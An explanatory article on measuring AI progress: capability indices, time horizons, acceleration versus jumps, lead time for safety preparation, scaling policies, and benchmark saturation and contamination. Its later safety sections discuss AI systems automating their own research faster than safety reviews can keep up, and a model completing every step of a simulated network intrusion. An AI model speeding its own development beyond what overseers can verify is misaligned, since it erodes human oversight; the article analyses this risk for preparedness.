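# Measuring the Rate and Acceleration of AI Progress: Benchmark Saturation, Capability Trends and Threshold Crossings

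## What are the level, rate and acceleration of AI capability?

Researchers measure AI progress by quantifying how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving, and whether that improvement is accelerating. AI companies do some of this work on their own systems. Outside organisations do much of the rest, including Epoch AI, a research institute that collects test results and publishes trends, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

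Many disputes in the field depend on the meaning of a few terms that people usually treat as interchangeable in everyday speech. "AI is advancing rapidly", "AI is accelerating" and "AI has made a leap" are different claims, and each needs different evidence.

### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

A model is a trained AI program that a company releases under a name, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, has about 16,000 questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score also depends on the wording of the instructions, the software around the model, and how much computing it may use on each answer, so two testers can report different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

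A single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so researchers also combine benchmarks. The best-known combination is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates one score for each model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The frontier is the best performance by any model at a given date. To trace it, researchers put the models in order of release and keep only those that beat every earlier one. Here is a selection from a table by Epoch AI that runs to December 2025:

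| Release | Model | ECI | On the frontier at release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | Yes |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | Yes |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | Yes |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | No |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | Yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Yes |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | Yes |
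| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | No |

Claude Opus 4.5 does not count because it came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro, even though it scored within a tenth of a point of GPT-5, which does count.

The trend line is a straight line through the remaining points. Researchers usually fit it by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points. They fit the line to all of these points because the frontier rises unevenly. It rose by less than one point in the year or so between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by ten points in the seven months between Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. Using only the first pair of models would give a rate of under one point a year, while using only the second would give more than seventeen.

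A chart with one point per model release can also make progress look faster just because companies start releasing models more often. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also ran its analysis on daily values, filling in the frontier between records, and reached broadly the same conclusions.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Take an invented index of AI capability and read it once a year.

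| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Gain in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 10, then 10 |
| Acceleration | 100 | 110 | 125 | 10, then 15 |

The level is the reading at a given date, which is 110 in Year 1 in both rows. The rate is how much the level rises per unit of time, initially 10 points a year here. Acceleration is how much the rate changes per unit of time, which is zero in the upper row and 5 points a year, per year, in the lower one. The rate is the first derivative of the level, and the acceleration is the second.

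News that a model is the best ever is about the level of capability and gives little information about the rate of progress. Both rows set a new record every year, but so would the series 100, 110, 112, in which progress has nearly stopped.

Researchers mostly report acceleration as a ratio of two rates. In the lower row, the ratio is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that the ECI is based on, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which they estimated from the data to be April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.689 after it, a ratio of about 1.95.

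They had a good reason to prefer a ratio of rates, which is that the units are arbitrary. On the paper's original scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65; on the ECI the same two models score 125.8 and 150. So is GPT-5 66% more capable than GPT-4, or 19%? Neither figure means anything, because each depends on where somebody put the zero. A ratio of rates does not have this problem. Add a constant to every score and the slopes stay as they were; multiply every score by a constant and both slopes grow by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. (Bending the scale, so that some stretches of it grow longer than others, is another matter, and it can create an acceleration or remove one.)

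METR's finding about Anthropic is a ratio of this kind. In a report of 5 November 2026, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR summarized the increase as roughly two years of historical progress in one. The ratio doesn't show whether the rate is still rising within the later period or rose once and then held steady.

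### Linear and logarithmic axes

Some measures of AI capability grow exponentially. The most frequently discussed is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year, it reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, so the yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours.

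On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 are evenly spaced and the series above curves upward ever more steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced and the same series forms a straight line, as does any quantity that grows exponentially. A quantity that starts at N and doubles every d months reaches N × 2^(t/d) after t months. Its base-2 logarithm is log₂N + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d.

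If a quantity grows exponentially and doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for time horizons, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year. A doubling time of four months would give a factor of 8 a year. Over two years, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 11 at the seven-month rate and 64 at the four-month rate.

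"Accelerating" can mean two things. It can mean that a quantity grows by more each year than the year before, which is true of all exponential growth, including a savings account at a fixed 3%. Or it can mean that the quantity grows faster than exponentially, so that its doubling time gets shorter and its line bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 accelerates only in the first sense, while 1, 2, 8, 64 accelerates in both, because its yearly growth factor rises from 2 to 4 to 8. From here on, acceleration in any quantity that doubles means that its doubling time is shrinking.

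Acceleration can be hard to see on a logarithmic chart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plotted the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, and got what looks like a fairly straight line. But revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in the part of 2026 he had data for. He traced the increase to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing by a factor of three to four a year and Anthropic by a factor of ten, so the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share grew. This can happen even when each company grows at a constant rate. If one company starts at 10 and triples every year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes 11, 40, 190, 1,270, and its yearly growth factor rises from 3.6 to 4.8 to 6.7.

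An index such as the ECI and a doubling quantity such as the time horizon show roughly the same trend in different units. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, the scores rose approximately linearly with the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They fitted the formula time horizon = exp(3.69 × score − 4.58). At the frontier's average pace of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months. A constant rate on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length, and acceleration on the index means that task length is growing faster than exponentially.

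### Jumps and lasting changes of rate

A jump is a one-time rise in level, after which the old rate may resume. It is easy to mistake for a lasting change in rate, but the two have very different consequences after a few years.

Suppose that an index has gained 10 points every half-year until it reaches 120, and that the next reading is 140.

| Reading | Jump, then the old rate | Lasting change of rate |
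|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 150 | 160 |
| 4 | 160 | 180 |

The first two readings cannot distinguish a jump from a faster rate, however accurate they are. A perfectly accurate third reading would, but real scores carry error. If each reading may be off by up to 8 points in either direction, a true score of 150 can be measured as 158 and a true score of 160 as 152, so the third reading may not settle the question. The ranges no longer overlap at the fourth reading, where a jump gives at most 168 and a faster rate gives at least 172.

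In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic fitted two lines to the frontier of its own models on the AECI. It placed the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models in turn and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint. With the break at the model just before Mythos Preview, the later line rests on only two points. This evidence was not enough to tell whether the trend would continue with future models, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know.

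The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successor) that a single jump at Mythos still fits the scores of the public models, but not once METR's later scores for Anthropic's unreleased models are included. That seems right, though the new points are few. METR named three unreleased models from 2026, all from Anthropic, which finished training between July and October.

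A jump and a change of rate can also happen together. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that their release coincided with a one-off rise on three of the four measures it examined, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

### Threshold crossings

A threshold crossing happens when a model first gains an ability that changes what it can do in the world or what rules apply to it. Security researchers test models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One of these, TLO, takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in at least one of ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Mythos Preview's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had already come very close, so the result does not imply a large jump in underlying ability. It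 was still a threshold crossing, because a model that can complete every step no longer needs a skilled human to finish the attack.

The level of capability can rise gradually while what a model can do changes suddenly. It can also rise a long way without crossing a threshold that matters.

Researchers cannot simply calculate the rate of AI progress from one test, because each test measures only a limited range of capability. The original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is a much better model. Similarly, o1 and o3, two OpenAI models released four months apart, would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark can measure the rate of progress only while the best models score in its middle range, and Ho and colleagues observe that models now pass through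 that range very quickly. After that the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models, and its flat scores look the same on a chart as a halt in progress.

Combining many benchmarks avoids this problem but can hide a large gain on any one of them. Ho and colleagues combined 38. In a plain average of that many, a model that goes from 0% to 100% on one benchmark and doesn't change on the other 37 gains only 2.6 points. Their method is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it also gives each model a single score. If the benchmark with the large gain tests a model's ability to break into corporate networks, a small rise in that score may be the only sign that the model has crossed a threshold.

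## Why do the rate and the acceleration matter for safety?

A dangerous new ability is easier to deal with if people have prepared for it. Developers need time to build safeguards, testers to design and run evaluations, and legislators to write rules. The faster capability rises, the less time they have. If the rate is changing, they may misjudge that time unless they account for the change.

### The argument from lead time

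Lead time is the time between a warning and the threshold crossing it warns of. The argument has three premises:

1. Preparing for a dangerous ability takes months or years.
2. The time available is the remaining gap to the threshold divided by the rate of progress.
3. If the rate is rising, a forecast that assumes a constant rate puts the crossing too late.

If all three are true, people who know only how capable models are today can't tell when to start preparing, and people who know the rate but ignore the acceleration may start too late.

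Preparation is slow. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to complying with part of the European Union's AI Act. This took nine months, according to the drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, even though the Act already existed. Companies face delays too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a security standard meant to stop criminals from stealing a model, and Anthropic expected meeting it to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

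Suppose a threshold lies 15 index points above the best current model. At 15 points a year, models reach it in 12 months. At 29 points a year, about 1.9 times as fast (METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic), they reach it in about six months. A nine-month drafting process would finish three months early at the slower rate and about three months late at the faster one.

Acceleration needs slightly more mathematics. If the rate starts at r points a year and rises by a points a year every year, capability rises by rt + ½at² points in t years. Setting this equal to the gap G and solving for t gives:

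t = (√(r² + 2aG) − r) / a

If r, a and G are all 15, t is 0.73 years, or about 9 months. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate of 15 points a year would have predicted 12 months, which is about three months too late. The table gives the time to the threshold, in months, for several gaps.

| Gap in points | Constant 15 a year | Constant 29 a year | Starts at 15, rises by 15 a year | Delay in a constant-15 forecast if the rate is rising |
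|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 24.0 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 9.2 |
| 45 | 36.0 | 18.6 | 19.7 | 16.3 |

The error grows faster than the gap. Tripling the gap from 15 points to 45 makes the forecast about five times as late. This is a problem for the slowest kinds of preparation, such as legislation, because they have to start while the threshold is still far away.

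The forecaster can revise the forecast, but much of the time to prepare will have passed by then. Six months into the 15-point example, the index has risen by 9.4 points, an average pace of almost 19 points a year. A new forecast that assumes this pace puts the crossing less than a month too late. But the crossing is now less than three months away, which is too little time for drafting that takes nine months.

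The size of the gap is the weakest part of the argument. People seldom know exactly where on an index a dangerous ability will appear, so real crossing dates are much less certain than these. The rate is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times a base of 15 points a year, which gives a lead time of 8 to 4.3 months for a 15-point gap.

### How often developers need to test

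The same division determines how often developers need to test their models. If a test triggers below the capability level that worries its designers, the gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the test and then keeps improving until the next one. For the model to stay within the buffer, the time between tests can't be longer than the buffer divided by the rate.

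With a buffer of 5 points, developers would have to test every 4 months if capability rises by 15 points a year, and about every 2 months if it rises by 29. Capability may also keep rising during testing. If a round of testing takes a month, that month has to be subtracted from the interval, which leaves 3 months at the slower rate and only about 1 at the faster, so doubling the rate cuts the interval by more than half.

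Anthropic used this reasoning in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each requiring stricter safeguards than the one below. It committed to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to reach a given ability without better training methods, so it rises with better methods as well as with more chips. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during testing. It also committed to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools. If a model triggered a test before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

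Tests scheduled by growth in effective compute, rather than by the calendar, come more often when progress speeds up. Figures from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrate this. Effective compute grows 9-fold a year at the baseline rate and 81-fold at the doubled rate, which is two years of baseline growth in one. A test at every fourfold increase would therefore come every 7.6 months at baseline and every 3.8 months at the doubled rate. If tests came every six months instead, effective compute would grow threefold between them at baseline and ninefold at the doubled rate, which exceeds a sixfold buffer.

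Anthropic did move to a six-month interval in October 2024. According to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. More seriously, Anthropic also acknowledged in the log that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. So even if the interval is the buffer divided by the rate, Anthropic had only a rough idea of the buffer in that domain.

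Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger alongside the six-month one, which covered fine-tuning and similar improvements. It used calendar time for those improvements because it had no good measure of them. The 2025 version of the policy also required informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next full round of testing. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

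A comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 replaced this system. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. A developer can meet these reporting deadlines without having any particular buffer.

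### Rules that depend on forecasts

Some rules call for developers to estimate when their models will cross a threshold. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a meeting of the taskforce for signatories to the EU's Code of Practice. One proposal there would require each provider to estimate when its future models may exceed the highest systemic risk tier reached by its existing models. The European Commission is also considering using aggregate forecasts across the industry.

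A provider has to assume something about the rate of progress to make such an estimate. Developers are well placed to make these estimates because they can see their own unreleased models. Combining their forecasts would reduce the effect of any one company's mistakes, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that they all make, and they could all easily make the mistake of assuming a constant rate.

Anthropic's current policy also has a threshold that depends on the rate. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because AI is automating research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A rule that requires observed acceleration gives less warning, because it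 takes several models to tell a lasting change of rate from a jump.

### Acceleration as a warning sign

Acceleration also matters because AI itself may be causing it. If AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, each model helps to produce the next one sooner, and the new model then does an even larger share of the work. The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled this feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that in his model, the early stages take slightly less time than one would naively expect and the later stages take much less, because by then AI is doing most of the work.

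Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that when AI models help build their successors, each iteration leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months and each one after that takes 20% less time than the last. The intervals are then 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 and 3.9 months. A four-month safety review fits into the first five intervals but not the sixth.

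Someone who watches only for fully automated research could miss most of this. METR made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress.

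A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough can also raise the rate of progress, and these gains need not compound, so acceleration alone doesn't prove that the loop has started. It is stronger evidence if investigators can rule out the other causes. The stakes of misjudging the cause are high. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. "Naive" is her own description, and the conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound.

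### Pacing development by a measured rate

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, published a statement on the day METR released its assessment. In the text reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he calls the speed of progress one of the most important questions in AI safety because how quickly progress is accelerating "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". More precisely, the rate determines how quickly the risks increase, and acceleration determines how soon an estimate of the rate goes out of date. He adds that outsiders struggle to judge the rate because most of the research happens inside the companies.

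Some people want to control the rate as well as measure it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, Scripps News reports. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

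The press accounts of Amodei's call give no figure for a safe pace, but one can be calculated with the lead-time formula. If safeguards need nine months and the threshold is 15 points away, they will be ready in time only if the index rises by no more than 20 points a year. Developers moving at 29 points a year would have to slow down by about a third. If the safeguards could be finished in six months, the limit would be 30 points a year and developers would not have to slow down. Delays lower the limit. If the index rises by 5 points in the first three months and the safeguards still need nine months, the limit falls to about 13 points a year.

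The best argument for pacing by a measured rate is that it gives "slow down" a definite meaning and involves no more slowing than the preparation requires. It is less clear whether companies would comply. Anthropic argued in its 2026 policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It commits to delaying development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

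### Objections

The rate of progress matters because the damage a model can do depends on society's defences as well as the model's capabilities, and defences take time to improve. A model that can shut down a power grid has the same capability whether it took one year to develop or ten, but the grid may be better defended after ten years. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023, when it noted that a model which at first needs the stricter safeguards of a higher safety level might later need only those of a lower one if biological or cyber defences advance. A limit on the rate still can't replace limits on capability, because slow progress beyond a threshold without safeguards is more dangerous than fast progress far below it, and extra time helps little if nobody uses it to prepare.

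Published rates also lag behind the models that companies keep to themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In the 15-point example, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 amounts to less than a month. The lag in capability level matters more, because if the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, a lead time of six months is really three.

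This is a better reason to give outside evaluators access than to give up on measuring. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". But access has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. Capability also keeps rising during a review, by about 6 points in 11 weeks at a rate of 29 points a year.

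Finally, if a rule limits the rate of progress, companies may try to lower the measured rate without slowing down. They could postpone tests or concentrate on skills that the index doesn't cover. The index in METR's assessment measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it leaves out many skills. Companies could also argue for a higher baseline. METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a rate of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times a baseline of 15 but only 1.5 times a baseline of 19.

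Anthropic's old testing schedule caused a milder version of this problem without any bad faith, because teams met the deadline in a way that undermined its purpose. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's explanation that the three-month rule had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

Regulators could make a rate rule harder to game by fixing the baseline in advance, using tests that developers haven't seen, and keeping separate limits for particular dangerous abilities. They would also need someone other than the developer to measure progress. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company decides whether progress has doubled, although it promises an outside review if its models cross that threshold and it significantly redacts the public Risk Report.

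## Why do benchmarks stop measuring progress?

Anyone who wants to limit the rate of AI progress needs a measure that keeps working for years, and few benchmarks do. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from a best score of about 5% to saturation in 14 months. Benchmarks stop measuring progress partly because AI improves quickly, but also because of how they turn ability into a score, faults in their questions, and what models have already seen in training.

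### The S-curve

Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a steady rise in ability can't produce a steady rise in score forever. Researchers usually describe the relationship with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Suppose the best model starts four units below the benchmark's difficulty and gains one unit every year.

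| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

Ability rises at a constant rate, but someone who saw only the scores would think that progress sped up until Year 4 and then slowed almost to a halt. The slope of the curve is score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 in the middle and about 0.018 at either end of the table. The same small improvement in ability therefore raises the score about 14 times as much in Year 4 as in Year 0 or Year 8.

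ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The gains from one model to the next were about 1, 6, 22 and 33 percentage points, which looks like dramatic acceleration.

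Inverting the formula gives ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)). On that scale the gains were 1.3, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4 units, so each model improved on the last by roughly the same amount. These gains took only about five months, which is very fast, but most of the apparent acceleration from model to model comes from the curve's shape. The conversion is rough because the formula is better suited to the share of questions answered correctly than to ARC-AGI-3's unusual scoring rule.

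That rule distorts the scale further. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model's score on each level it completes is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared and capped at 100%. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%. Halving its actions three times raises its score to 4%, then 16%, then 64%.

### The floor and the ceiling

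FrontierMath couldn't separate the original GPT from GPT-2, and WinoGrande couldn't separate o1 from o3, because each pair falls on a flat end of the curve. The floor can be above 0%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, Epoch AI notes, it is the 25% that a model gets by guessing.

A benchmark with few questions becomes uninformative sooner. Tier 4 has 43 problems, and scores normally come from the 41 that are private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model that gets 21 right instead of 20 has an estimated ability about 0.1 units higher. Going from 39 to 40 raises the estimate by 0.7 units, so one lucky answer can look like more than eight months of progress in the example above. A perfect score gives no estimate because the formula returns infinity.

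Published scores for Claude Fable 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 differ by the equivalent of one problem out of 41. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives 88%, which matches 36 correct answers. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, gives 90.2%, which matches 37. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40.

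A model can be at the ceiling of one benchmark and close to the floor of the next. 量子位 reports that Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set that requires formally verified proofs of open problems. Astra's score on the older set can't show how much it could still improve, and its score on the newer one gives only a rough idea.

### Faulty questions

Some benchmarks have a ceiling well below 100% because some of their answer keys or tests are wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath and removed 7 more. If a model couldn't score on any of those 19 problems, its highest possible score on Tier 4 was 62%. Across all of FrontierMath, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of problems.

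The corrections change how earlier results should be interpreted. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports a record of 31% in January 2026, or 15 of 48 problems. That may have been about half the achievable score. By June, GPT-5.5 was scoring about 75% on the corrected set, so a chart that joins the two figures would combine improvement in the models with the effect of correcting the questions.

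SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch, and the project's tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it would stop using it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed and reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gives that figure as the share of the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500.

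Even 16% is enough to cause a plateau. A model that failed only those 82 tasks would score about 84%, and the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At 80.9%, a model fails about 96 tasks, most of which could be flawed. This is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that the benchmark's error rate was relatively low. A small share of flawed tasks has little effect while models still fail many good ones, but as models solve the good tasks, the flawed ones come to make up most of the remaining failures.

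Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review patches that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of the patches. So a score on SWE-bench Verified can understate a model's ability on some tasks and overstate it on others, and the two errors needn't cancel out.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken and that scores on the full public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task but no broken ones would score about 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because their tests accepted wrong answers or because it had seen the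 original fixes.

### Leaked questions

Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. SWE-bench is particularly vulnerable to this because its problems and fixes are both public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

Suppose a model would solve half of a benchmark's questions on merit, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of all the questions. It gets that fifth right and half of the rest, so it scores 60%. Under the formula, the extra ten points look like a gain of 0.4 units of ability, or about five months of progress in the earlier example. The effect is largest for weak models, because strong ones would have solved most of the leaked questions anyway. A leak can therefore make progress look like an early jump followed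 by a slowdown.

It is hard to measure how much memorisation contributes to scores. Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who studied two older sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They found a gap of 32–62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most similar to training data and those least similar. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because common exercises may also be easier. Developers know about the problem. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it noted in a footnote that its checks had flagged possible memorisation on a subset of SWE-bench problems, but it still reported the scores.

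Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine difficulty and leakage in one expression for how well a question separates the best models:

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ peaks at zero, where the question's difficulty matches the best models' ability, and exposure runs from 0 for an unseen question to 1 for a fully predictable one. This is an assumption of their model, not a measurement, but it explains why writing harder questions isn't enough. Even a very hard question has zero discriminating power if every model has memorised it.

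### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training its models on many tasks similar to those in the benchmark, even if the models never see the benchmark's questions. The models do improve at that kind of task, but people read the score as evidence of a broader ability, which may have improved much less.

Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 may be an example. Anthropic developed the model after ARC Prize had published the benchmark and its format. The Decoder compares the result with one on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that type of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead attributes the ARC-AGI-3 result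 to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and a single private benchmark can't separate them.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure saturation systematically. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, it calls the benchmark stagnated, since better models may spread the scores out again.

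To calculate their saturation index, they take the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n. They then compute:

1. standard error = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)
2. R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error
3. index = exp(−R²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high. For a benchmark with 400 questions, top-five scores between 88% and 90% give an index of 0.96. If the fifth model scores 80% instead, the index is 0.45. The study calculates standard error with √n in place of the usual n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

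Akhtar and colleagues applied this to 60 text-based benchmarks, taken mainly from large developers' reports and widely cited papers, and recorded 14 properties of each. Of the 60, 29 had a high or very high index.

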